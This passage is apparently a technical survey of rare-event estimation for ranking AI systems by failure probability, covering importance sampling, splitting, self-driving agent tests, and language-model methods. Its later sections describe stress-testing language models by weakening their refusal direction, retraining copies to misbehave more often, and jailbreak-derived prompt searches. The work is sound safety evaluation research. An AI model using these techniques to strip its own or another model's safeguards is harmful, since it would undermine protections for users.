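Weighting also reduces the number of runs needed for a fixed-confidence guarantee, because that number depends on the largest value one run can contribute. Suppose all of A's failures come from a category that makes up 520 of every 100,000 prompts, so that no weight exceeds 0.0052, and B's weights are smaller. Under the rule for capped losses in the section on CVaR, detecting a gap of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence then takes about 16,000 runs of each system. Plain counting, where a failure counts as 1, takes 600 million under the same rule. But the guarantee with weighting holds only if the system never fails outside the sampled category.

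### How a dangerous system can look safe

Each system needs its own sampling distribution, because different systems fail on different inputs. If a distribution misses a system's main failure region, the estimate for that system is too low, and the weighted results may not reveal the error. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a system that has one normally distributed input and fails when that input is very high or very low. A sampler centred on the high failures gives an estimate close to the probability of those failures alone, usually with a small apparent error.

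Their setting can produce a false ranking of two systems like A and B. Let the input X have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fails when X is at least 4 or at most −3.6, and B fails when X is at least 3.72. The tester has found only the high failures, so the sampler for A draws X from a normal distribution centred on 4, and the one for B from a normal distribution centred on 3.72. After 10,000 weighted runs of each system, typical results are:

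| System | True failure probability | Estimate | Apparent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 | 2.1% |
| B | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 2.0% |

A is almost twice as dangerous as B but looks three times safer. The sampler for A would reach the low failures about once in 70 trillion runs. Because A's low estimate also has a small standard deviation, the allocation rule would give A only a quarter of the runs. Even if A got all of them, its estimate would converge more tightly on the wrong value.

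This error harms a search for the safest system more than a search for the worst. Suppose there are ten systems, and each sampler has an independent 10% chance of missing so much that its system looks safer than all the others. The search for the worst fails if this happens to the worst system, which has a probability of 10%. The search for the safest fails if it happens to any of the nine less safe systems, which has a probability of 61%. Choosing the system with the lowest estimate therefore tends to select the one with the worst sampler.

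One remedy is a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of inputs, such as 10%, from the deployment distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so an undiscovered failure region cannot make the variance arbitrarily large. But a short test may still miss the region. In 10,000 runs of A, the 1,000 defensive runs have only a 15% chance of hitting the low failures. A single hit would have a weight of almost 10 and raise the estimate to about 10 in 10,000, five times the true value. That should prompt the tester to look for a second failure region and build a new sampler.

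*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) recommends another precaution, which is to do plain runs alongside the weighted ones. A hundred thousand plain runs of A would produce about 19 failures, while the weighted estimate implies three. A hidden failure region with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to make B as dangerous as A. To rule one out by the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 30,000 plain runs of B without a failure outside the known region. The comparison then takes roughly 31,000 runs instead of 158,000, a reduction by a factor of about 5 rather than about 260.

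The tester can also pool the samplers, drawing inputs for every system from an equal mixture of all K sampling distributions. If the search on B finds a type of input on which A also fails, the test of A will include it. Pooling can increase an input's weight, but to no more than K times what it would be with the system's own sampler. Pooling does not help with a failure region that none of the searches has found.

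### Finding all the important failure regions

For normally distributed inputs, theory describes what a sampler has to cover. A dominating point is the most likely failure within one part of the failure region. In the example, A has two, at 4 and −3.6. With several input variables, the dominating points form the smallest set such that every failure x satisfies

(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

for at least one point a in the set, where λ is the mean of the inputs and Σ their covariance matrix. Geometrically, every failure lies beyond a plane through one of the points.

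Arief and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, a mixture of normal distributions centred on all the dominating points is efficient, meaning that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only as a power of ln(1/p). With plain counting, it grows in proportion to 1/p. For A, an equal mixture centred on 4 and −3.6 has a relative error of 2.5 per run, so 10,000 runs would estimate the full failure probability to within about 2.5%.

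A sampler also loses precision if its centre is slightly wrong. In *Rare-Event Simulation without Structural Information*, Huang, Lam and Zhao (2018) first spread test inputs evenly over the possible range, then centred the sampler on the most likely input that had failed. They prove that if this point is d standard deviations from the true dominating point, the upper bound on the average squared weighted loss rises by a factor of e^(d²), which is 2.7 when d is 1 and about 8,000 when d is 3. In a two-dimensional test with one convex failure region, their method needed roughly half as many runs as sampling evenly throughout. The theory does not cover several separate failure regions. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) also builds its sampler around the most likely failure and gives an explicit error bound. Both bounds are for normally distributed inputs.

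The cross-entropy method searches for a good sampler step by step and needs a graded loss to guide it:

1. Draw inputs from the current distribution, starting with the deployment distribution, and run the system on them.
2. Find the loss level that the worst 1% to 20% of these runs exceed. If it is already above the catastrophic threshold, use the threshold instead.
3. Fit a new distribution to the inputs above that level, using likelihood ratios to correct for how the tester drew them.
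4. Repeat until the sampler produces catastrophic losses often enough, then draw fresh runs from it to estimate the failure probability.

The fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ideal distribution to the sampler, and the result depends on the family of distributions the tester allows. A single bell-shaped distribution cannot represent two distant failure regions well, and chance in the early runs may determine which one it covers. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe a similar weakness in methods that move one sampling distribution towards the most promising run. Their own method uses several distributions at once, weights each run by the mixture of all of them, and reuses runs from earlier rounds. On benchmark problems, it gave more precise estimates with less computation than competing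 methods.

Finding every region may not be necessary. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the usual criterion, relative error, gives too much importance to minor regions. If A's second region began at −5 instead of −3.6, it would contain less than 1% of the failure probability. The sampler centred on 4 would have a theoretical relative error of 37 million per run, because a hit on that region would have an enormous weight. But such a hit would practically never occur, so the estimate would be less than 1% too low, apart from ordinary sampling noise.

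Bai and colleagues therefore propose probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to the truth with high probability after a moderate number of runs, but allows its variance to be huge. They prove that, for a broad class of light-tailed problems, a sampler covering only the most important dominating points meets this requirement. In a comparison, the missed probability is harmless if it is much smaller than the gap between the systems. For example, missing 1% of A's failures would not change how A ranks against B. However, it is hard to know that the missed region is minor. Bai and colleagues warn of underestimation and recommend the older criterion when a tester can find all the dominating points.

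Arief and colleagues take a more cautious approach and estimate an upper bound. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, first runs the system on inputs spread over the whole range and trains a neural network to predict which inputs fail. It then enlarges the predicted failure region until it contains the true one. This step assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that a failing input still fails if any of its coordinates becomes more extreme. Under this assumption, an input is certainly safe if the tester has seen a safe input at least as extreme in every coordinate.

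In the second stage, the method searches for the dominating points of the enlarged region one by one and samples from a mixture centred on them. This stage needs no further runs of the system, since the network decides which inputs count as failures. The guarantee is that, except with a small probability δ, the estimate p̂ is not much too low:

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) < δ,

where ε is the tolerated relative shortfall. The estimate may be far too high, and Arief and colleagues call the guarantee "relaxed" for this reason.

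Upper bounds alone cannot rank systems. If the bounds for A and B are 5 and 8 in 10,000, either could be worse. Arief and colleagues also describe a lower bound, based on a region that lies wholly inside the true one. A developer can call A worse once A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound, which may take many first-stage runs if the systems are similar. For language models, the main obstacle is the assumption, because prompts have no obvious coordinates along which a failing prompt can be changed and still fail.

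### Many input variables

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the input has many variables, because the weight is a product with one factor for each variable. Suppose the sampler is off by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 500 variables that don't affect failures. The total distance d is √500 × 0.1, or about 2.2, and the factor e^(d²) is about 150. If each error is 0.2, the factor is almost 500 million. Most runs then have weights close to zero and a few have very large ones, so the estimate depends on whether the test includes one of those few. Botev and Kroese call this degeneration of the likelihood ratio in *An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting* (2008), and report a consensus against using such ratios in high-dimensional problems.

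Splitting avoids likelihood ratios. It divides the path to a catastrophe into levels ν₁ < ν₂ < … < ν_m, where ν_m is the catastrophic threshold, and uses the product rule:

P(L > ν_m) = P(L > ν₁) × P(L > ν₂ | L > ν₁) × … × P(L > ν_m | L > ν_{m−1}).

The tester runs the system on ordinary inputs and keeps those with losses above the first level. The tester then copies these inputs and changes the copies at random, keeping their losses above that level and preserving their distribution. The share of changed copies with losses above the second level estimates the second factor, and the same steps are repeated for each later level. Engineers call this version subset simulation. For an AI agent, an older form of splitting may be more natural. The tester saves the state of each episode that reaches a danger level, such as gaining access to a password, and continues the episode several times from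 that state.

If a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ is the product of five factors of 0.1, and the runs at each level are independent, the relative error per run is about 15. That is higher than the 5 in the weighted example, but the variance is about 440 times lower than with plain counting. By the same calculation, A and B would need about 3,500 runs in total. In practice the copies resemble each other, so more runs are needed.

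Botev and Kroese tested their version on a network of 150 connections with random lengths, where the rare event was a shortest path longer than 6. They chose the levels in a small preliminary run so that about a tenth of the samples passed each one. In a typical run, the levels were 3.27, 3.76, 4.27, 4.68, 5.04, 5.43, 5.80 and 6, and the shares that passed were between 9% and 14%, except for 30% at the last. Their product is about 6 in 100 million. With about 2.8 million samples for each method, the results over ten repetitions were:

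| Method | Average estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 106% |
| Cross-entropy with fewer variables in the weights | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 33% |
| Splitting | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1% |

The basic cross-entropy estimate was only a third of the splitting estimate. If a developer had used cross-entropy for one system and splitting for another, this difference alone could have reversed their ranking. Botev and Kroese calculated the errors by repeating the whole procedure, including the search for a sampler. This can reveal instability that wouldn't be visible in a single run, although every repetition could still miss the same region.

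Splitting, too, can miss the type of input that causes most catastrophes, because that type may be rare among the runs that pass the first level. If none of its runs are copied, and small random changes to the other inputs cannot produce it, the later levels never include it. Arief and colleagues warn of this for systems whose structure is unknown. Splitting also needs a graded loss, so a record of only whether a catastrophe occurred is not enough.

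### Experiments with driving and walking agents

Much of the work on complete AI systems comes from tests of self-driving cars, where researchers call the approach accelerated evaluation. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) used importance sampling to avoid the long simulations that plain counting requires. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to two driving programs on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of motorway with five other cars. They counted a run as dangerous if the shortest time to a collision fell below a threshold.

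The other cars followed a model of human drivers learned from recorded traffic. The sampler could change their starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the neural network that controlled them. O'Kelly and colleagues kept these changes within narrow limits, partly to prevent unstable likelihood ratios. The sampler learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the cars behind it by 20%.

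For the first program, which relied mainly on laser distance measurements, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. O'Kelly and colleagues then compared 100,000 weighted runs with plain counting. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors:

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Weighted, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
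| 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |

At the lowest threshold, weighting reduced the variance by a factor of about 2.5, but this comparison leaves out the 500,000 simulations used for the search. If the developer had used all 600,000 simulations for plain counting, the standard error would have been about 0.45, half that of the weighted estimate. At a threshold of 0.19, the weighted estimate is about a fifth below the estimate from the 1.3 million plain runs, a difference of 2.5 standard errors.

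The second program used camera images and was about 15 times slower to simulate. After a search of 20 rounds with 1,000 simulations each, the sampler produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. At a threshold of 0.22, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 5.9 ± 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 11.3 ± 4.6 from as many plain runs. Weighting saved effort here even with the search included. But the weighted estimates were lower than the plain ones at all four thresholds. At 0.24, the weighted estimate was 19 ± 3 and the plain one was 43 ± 9. This could be chance, since the four estimates come from the same runs, or the sampler may have missed some kinds of accident. An error this large would be enough to reverse the order of A and B.

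O'Kelly and colleagues tested the two programs at different thresholds and did not rank them. Their figures still suggest that the second program is safer, if the traffic was the same in both tests. The first program fell below 0.20 in about 186 of 100,000 runs. The second fell below 0.22 in about 11 of 100,000, and it must have fallen below 0.20 no more often than that, so the first program fell below 0.20 at least 16 times as often as the second.

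Uesato and colleagues compared several agents in simulated driving and in control of a simulated humanoid body. Plain testing sometimes missed an agent's failures even when it used as much computing as the agent's training. Their method trains a failure predictor on data from related but less robust agents, which fail often enough to provide examples, and then tests the final agent mostly in situations where the predicted risk is high. It weights the results to correct the estimated failure probability for this uneven sampling. The tester can also reuse data from the agent's training. The method found failures and estimated their probability several orders of magnitude faster than plain testing, in minutes to hours instead of days.

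A further experiment used weighted estimates to select among 50 agents. It divided the runs equally, whereas the allocation rule would give more runs to agents with noisy estimates or close rivals. The approach depends on weaker agents failing in the same situations as stronger ones. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor has no examples of the new kind, and the agent that fails this way may look like the safest of the 50.

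Very few published procedures combine importance sampling with ranking and selection. The components exist, since Glynn and Juneja's general decay-rate theory covers weighted losses, and Bhattacharjee and Juneja allow the computing effort per run to differ between systems. But their procedure for rare failures uses plain failure counts. Ahn and Kim, who in 2023 described their work as the first attempt to select by tail probabilities within this theory, avoided importance sampling because it requires tuning, though they thought it might be worth exploring in some cases. Comparing systems adds to this work because the developer has to find and check a sampler for each one, even those that turn out not to affect the choice.

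## Estimating the probability of a rare output from a language model

Importance sampling is harder to apply to language models than to driving programs. A tester can shift the positions and speeds in a driving test a little at a time, but a prompt is a string of discrete tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Researchers have therefore begun with a narrow version of the problem, in which the failure is a single output token.

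Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw prompts at random from a known distribution and have the model output the token it rates highest, so only the prompt is random. They try to estimate the probability p that the model outputs a chosen target token. The target tokens are harmless and stand in for catastrophic outputs because brute force can establish how often they occur.

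Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompts came from eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal digits, Python code ending in a colon, and English or Spanish words, with every token drawn independently. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) prompts of each kind and usually picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 model runs, too few for even the most common target to appear once on average.

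### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position i of the prompt:

g_i(x) is proportional to f_i(x) exp(s_i(x)/T).

Here f_i(x) is the original probability of token x, and s_i(x) approximates how much x raises the model's score for the target token on average. The constant T controls how far the sampler departs from the original distribution. With T = 1, if one token's s is 2 points higher than another's, the sampler multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by about seven. The method computes s from gradients, which measure how the target's score responds to small changes in the input, and updates s after each batch of prompts.

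ITGIS treats each token position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens are identical. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by weighting whole prompts by exp(target score / T). It samples prompts with a random walk that replaces one token at a time, using gradients to propose replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted this proposal step from a program that searches for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training.

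Both methods need to find prompts that produce the target. This may be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the hashes as random numbers gives the probability immediately.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) needs no example of the failure. It works with the model's final activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its score for every token. The method has four steps:

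1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the final activations.
2. Rescale them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would produce the target, and split each recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder.
4. Combine every first part with every remainder, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

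Suppose three prompts have first parts worth 1, 4 and 2 points towards the target and remainders worth 5, 1 and 2, and the target appears when the total exceeds 8. The actual totals are 6, 5 and 4, so no prompt produces the target. Pairing each first part with each remainder gives nine combinations, of which only 4 + 5 exceeds 8, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts there are 4.3 billion combinations, but sorting the first parts makes it unnecessary to check each one.

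If both parts contribute equally, QLD needs about 1/√p prompts to detect a target with probability p, or 10,000 prompts when p is 10⁻⁸. If one part contributes twice as much as the other, it needs about 28,000 for the same probability. If only one part contributes, QLD has no advantage over plain counting.

The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. If large first parts rarely occur together with large remainders in real prompts, the estimate is too high. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more prompts, its results improved for a while and then levelled off, but they were still worse than those of the importance samplers.

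They measured the error of an estimate p̂ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first converted every estimate x into ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to make the loss small on other target tokens. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
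|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row is plain counting, which would give nearly every token an estimate of zero. Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores.

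### A different score, a different winner

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to converting the estimates. Choosing *a*, *b* and *c* requires the true probabilities, which a tester does not have in practice. The conversion also hides two kinds of error, because *b* replaces estimates of zero with a reasonable value and *a* corrects estimates that are all too high by the same factor.

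They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The tester chooses α according to whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor have about the same loss. That loss is roughly 3 for a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100 and 59 for a factor of 1,000. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more, and α = 2 gives almost exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

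Parulekar and Liu also propose an estimator called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to the final activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from 65,536 prompts and starts with 2,000 activation vectors. A vector's danger level is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the target has the top score once the level reaches zero. At each stage, the method keeps the 40% of vectors with the highest danger levels, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy in 900 small random steps, none of which may take it below the current level. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 stages.

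Without the conversion, and with α = 1.5, the average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The importance samplers went from best to worst, mainly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Correcting an error in QLD's published code also helped QLD. QLD and GA-AMLS nearly tie on the two-layer model because of the hexadecimal prompts. Without those prompts, their averages would be 52 and 19.

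At α = 2, QLD had a lower loss than GA-AMLS on all three models (857 versus 4,547 on the largest). QLD tends to overestimate, which this loss penalises only lightly, while GA-AMLS sometimes underestimates badly. GA-AMLS is also much slower, taking about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 for QLD.

The reference values are themselves uncertain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the least certain values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, although it still did better on the rarest remaining tokens.

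### When biased estimates still give the right order

A developer who only wants to rank two models can use estimates with a large error if the error is the same for both. If QLD overestimates both failure probabilities by a factor of 500, the worse model still has the higher estimate. The ranking could be wrong if the error differs between the models.

Parulekar and Liu's results suggest that QLD's error differs between models. For Python prompts ending in a colon, its average losses at α = 2 were 5.3, 4.9 and 4.1 on the one-, two- and four-layer models. If overestimates account for nearly all of this loss, the estimates were typically about 550, 360 and 170 times too high. A token with the same true probability in all three models would then appear about three times as likely in the smallest as in the largest. That difference is enough to reverse the order of configurations A and B, which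 differ by a factor of two.

GA-AMLS can also underestimate the probability if its fitted distribution has thinner tails than the model's real activations. In a test on hexadecimal prompts, a normal distribution gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 tokens. The distribution that Parulekar and Liu normally use did so for one token, and a heavier-tailed one did so for none. The choice of distribution made little difference on two other kinds of prompt. A distribution that works for one model could therefore make another look much safer than it is.

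Repeating the estimate removes little of the error. In a test with five runs per token, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from differences between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS. If the errors for two models had the same spread and were independent and normally distributed, QLD would misrank two models whose failure probabilities differ tenfold 12% to 35% of the time.

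This calculation is probably too pessimistic for two configurations of the same model, because their activations are similar and the errors in their estimates should partly cancel. Neither paper tests this; both measure the error of each estimate but do not report how often a method ranks two models correctly. A developer could check for unequal bias by applying the method to outputs that occur once in 1,000 to 100,000 runs, which are common enough to count directly in each model. Correcting for the bias found this way would not remove all of it, because QLD's overestimation grows as the targets become rarer.

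### From one token to a whole answer

Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and deployed models choose tokens partly at random. Most newer work therefore fixes the prompt and estimates the probability that the answer is harmful, called the prompt's elicitation probability.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a less safe version of the model. They compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then weaken that direction so that the model refuses less often. They weight each harmful answer by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. To keep these weights stable, they can mix the two models' token probabilities, or generate only the beginning of an answer with the altered model and the rest with the original, so that the weight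 depends only on the beginning. They use the cross-entropy method on 10% of the test queries to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix and when to switch.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 plainly sampled answers per query, so estimates far below 10⁻⁴ are unverified. An estimate for a single prompt is a poor basis for choosing a model, because rewording the prompt can change which model looks safest. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimates were 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B, 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Across 25 harmless-looking rewordings of that question, the highest estimate was 0.14 for Qwen and about 0.0015 for each of the other two models.

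Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the unwanted behaviour to build and tune the altered model, and that these may be hard to obtain if the behaviour is very rare. Yang and colleagues retrain a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often, guided by a substitute score that gives a signal even before the first failure occurs. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the method strengthens this penalty when a few answers begin to account for most of the total weight.

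They tested more than 300 rare events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For particular tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 answers per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That accuracy is impressive for such rare events but less useful for ranking, because two estimates that are each wrong by a factor of 16 in opposite directions can reverse the order of systems whose true probabilities differ by up to about 250 times.

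### Splitting partly written answers

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply splitting while the model writes. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and after 20 tokens two of them look dangerous. The method copies these two until there are 50 and reduces the other 98 to 50. The dangerous group keeps its total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The model continues all 100 answers, and the method regroups them at later checkpoints. If five of the copies become harmful and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

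The model's own activations indicate which beginnings look dangerous. If this signal is poor, the estimate is still correct on average, but it varies more. For large numbers of answers, each checkpoint adds approximately

Σ_b π_b² (U_b + V_b) / α_b

to the variance, before division by the number of answers. Here π_b is the probability that an ordinary answer falls into group b, and α_b is the share of answers the method gives that group. U_b measures how much the next stretch of text can change the chance of failure, and V_b how much that chance already differs within the group. A good signal puts beginnings with similar chances of failure together, which makes V_b small.

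This is an advantage over QLD and GA-AMLS for ranking models, because more runs eventually correct the order. In a short test, however, a weak signal usually produces many estimates that are too low and a few that are much too high. If the signal is weaker for one model than for another, the model with the weaker signal will tend to look safer than it is. Another advantage is that testers can change the definition of harm, reuse the same answers, and still get estimates that are correct on average.

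*SCARCE* (2026) also uses splitting, but learns from data how close an output is to failure. According to the paper, ordinary subset simulation needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a failure probability near 10⁻⁵, where plain counting needs ten million. *SCARCE* aims to estimate the chance of a policy violation per turn when a given fraction of users are adversarial, which is closer to what a developer needs than the probability for one prompt.

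*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a complete answer, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. The method accepts or rejects each new version according to a score, which moves the answers towards extreme values, and then reweights the results. Dorman and colleagues used it to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each approach, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could measure. Doubling the length of the runs still changed some of the smallest estimates by almost 100%.

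The method needs a score that changes gradually. When the failure is all or nothing, Dorman and colleagues recommend constructing a substitute score. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

These studies judge their methods mainly by how accurately or efficiently they estimate probabilities. Angell and colleagues found by brute-force counting that Llama and Qwen swapped ranks as the number of answers grew. This would have been a natural test of ranking, but they did not check whether importance sampling gives the same order with fewer answers.

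### Long answers and chains of actions

Long answers destabilise importance sampling, as inputs with many variables do, because every token multiplies the weight by a ratio. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared weight is about 2.7 for an answer of 100 tokens but about 22,000 for one of 1,000 tokens. A reasoning model or an agent can easily write thousands of tokens before anything harmful happens.

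Splitting avoids these ratios but requires a signal of which unfinished episodes are becoming dangerous. The ideal signal would be the probability that an episode eventually ends in a catastrophe, but Yang and colleagues note that, before the first token, this is the probability the tester wants to estimate. In practice the tester has to use a rougher signal, such as the model's activations or another model's assessment.

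Agents also depend on other people and programs. Angell and colleagues outline, but have not tested, an extension to conversations with a simulated user, where the weight includes only the ratios for the model's own turns. For an agent that sends e-mails or deletes files, the tester would also need a simulated environment, and splitting would require restoring it to an earlier state many times. Defining failure is less of an obstacle. Wu and Hilton suggest having a second model answer a fixed question about the output, such as whether a program contains bugs, though the result then also depends on that grader's mistakes.

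### What an outside tester can use

Most of these methods need access to the inside of the model:

| Method | Random part | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and MHIS | Prompt | Gradients |
| QLD and GA-AMLS | Prompt | Final activations and the layer that turns them into token scores |
| Altered activations | Answer | Ability to change activations, and token probabilities |
| Iterative Unalignment | Answer | Weights, to retrain a copy |
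| Splitting of partly written answers | Answer | Ability to continue a partial answer, and activations for the signal |
| Rewriting the ends of answers | Answer | Ability to continue a partial answer |

A company can do all of this with its own models. Regulators, customers and independent evaluators can do it with models with public weights, but companies usually offer their strongest models only through an interface that returns text. Dorman and colleagues emphasise that their method needs only completions, although the interface must let the tester supply the beginning of an answer. Liu and colleagues' splitting method could also work through such an interface if a separate program judged the unfinished text, because any way of grouping the answers gives a correct estimate on average.

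An evaluator may have full access to one model but only text from another. If the evaluator uses QLD for the first and plain counting for the second, the first estimate may be hundreds of times too high and the second will probably be zero. The first model would then look worse even if both failed equally often.

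## Comparing language models by their most dangerous queries

Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 queries to two models, samples one answer per query from each, and sees no harmful answers. The models may still differ greatly in risk. One might answer its most dangerous query harmfully once in 200 samples, the other only once in a billion. The elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer to a given query is harmful, so the developer can use it to compare the models even when neither fails in the test.

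*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the risk of a much larger deployment. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, explains in its summary that this is needed because a jailbreak may look useless after thousands of test attempts but still succeed somewhere in a million attempts after release.

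If the failure is one fixed output, the tester can compute the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities in a single pass. If many different answers count as failures, the tester has to sample and grade answers to every query, or use the importance sampling described in the previous section. Jones and colleagues mostly used the single-pass method. They wrote one harmful target answer for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability of that exact answer or of a key word in it. Angell and colleagues see this reliance on hand-written answers as a limitation. It matters for comparisons because a model that gives the same harmful information in other words will look safer than it is.

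### Three measures of deployment risk

Let p₁, …, p_n be the elicitation probabilities of the n queries that a model will receive in deployment. Jones and colleagues define three measures. The worst-query risk is the largest of the p_i. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

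1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because small probabilities add up. Its average over random draws of n queries is 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the mean elicitation probability, which is the probability that one run with a random query fails. Two models therefore rank in the same order by average aggregate risk for every n, but their order by worst-query risk can change with n because a larger deployment includes rarer queries.

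### The straight-line forecast

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand has −1.9, one half has 0.37, and 0.99 has 4.6. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast on this scale always converts back to a probability below 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions this share falls roughly exponentially at high scores, so that

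ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative slope a. The reasoning resembles the tail-index ranking of losses, but the extrapolation runs over queries and not over the losses of single runs. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score counts as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds, the second highest as the level for two in 1,001, and so on.

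The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), serves as the forecast for the worst of n queries. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

−ln n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

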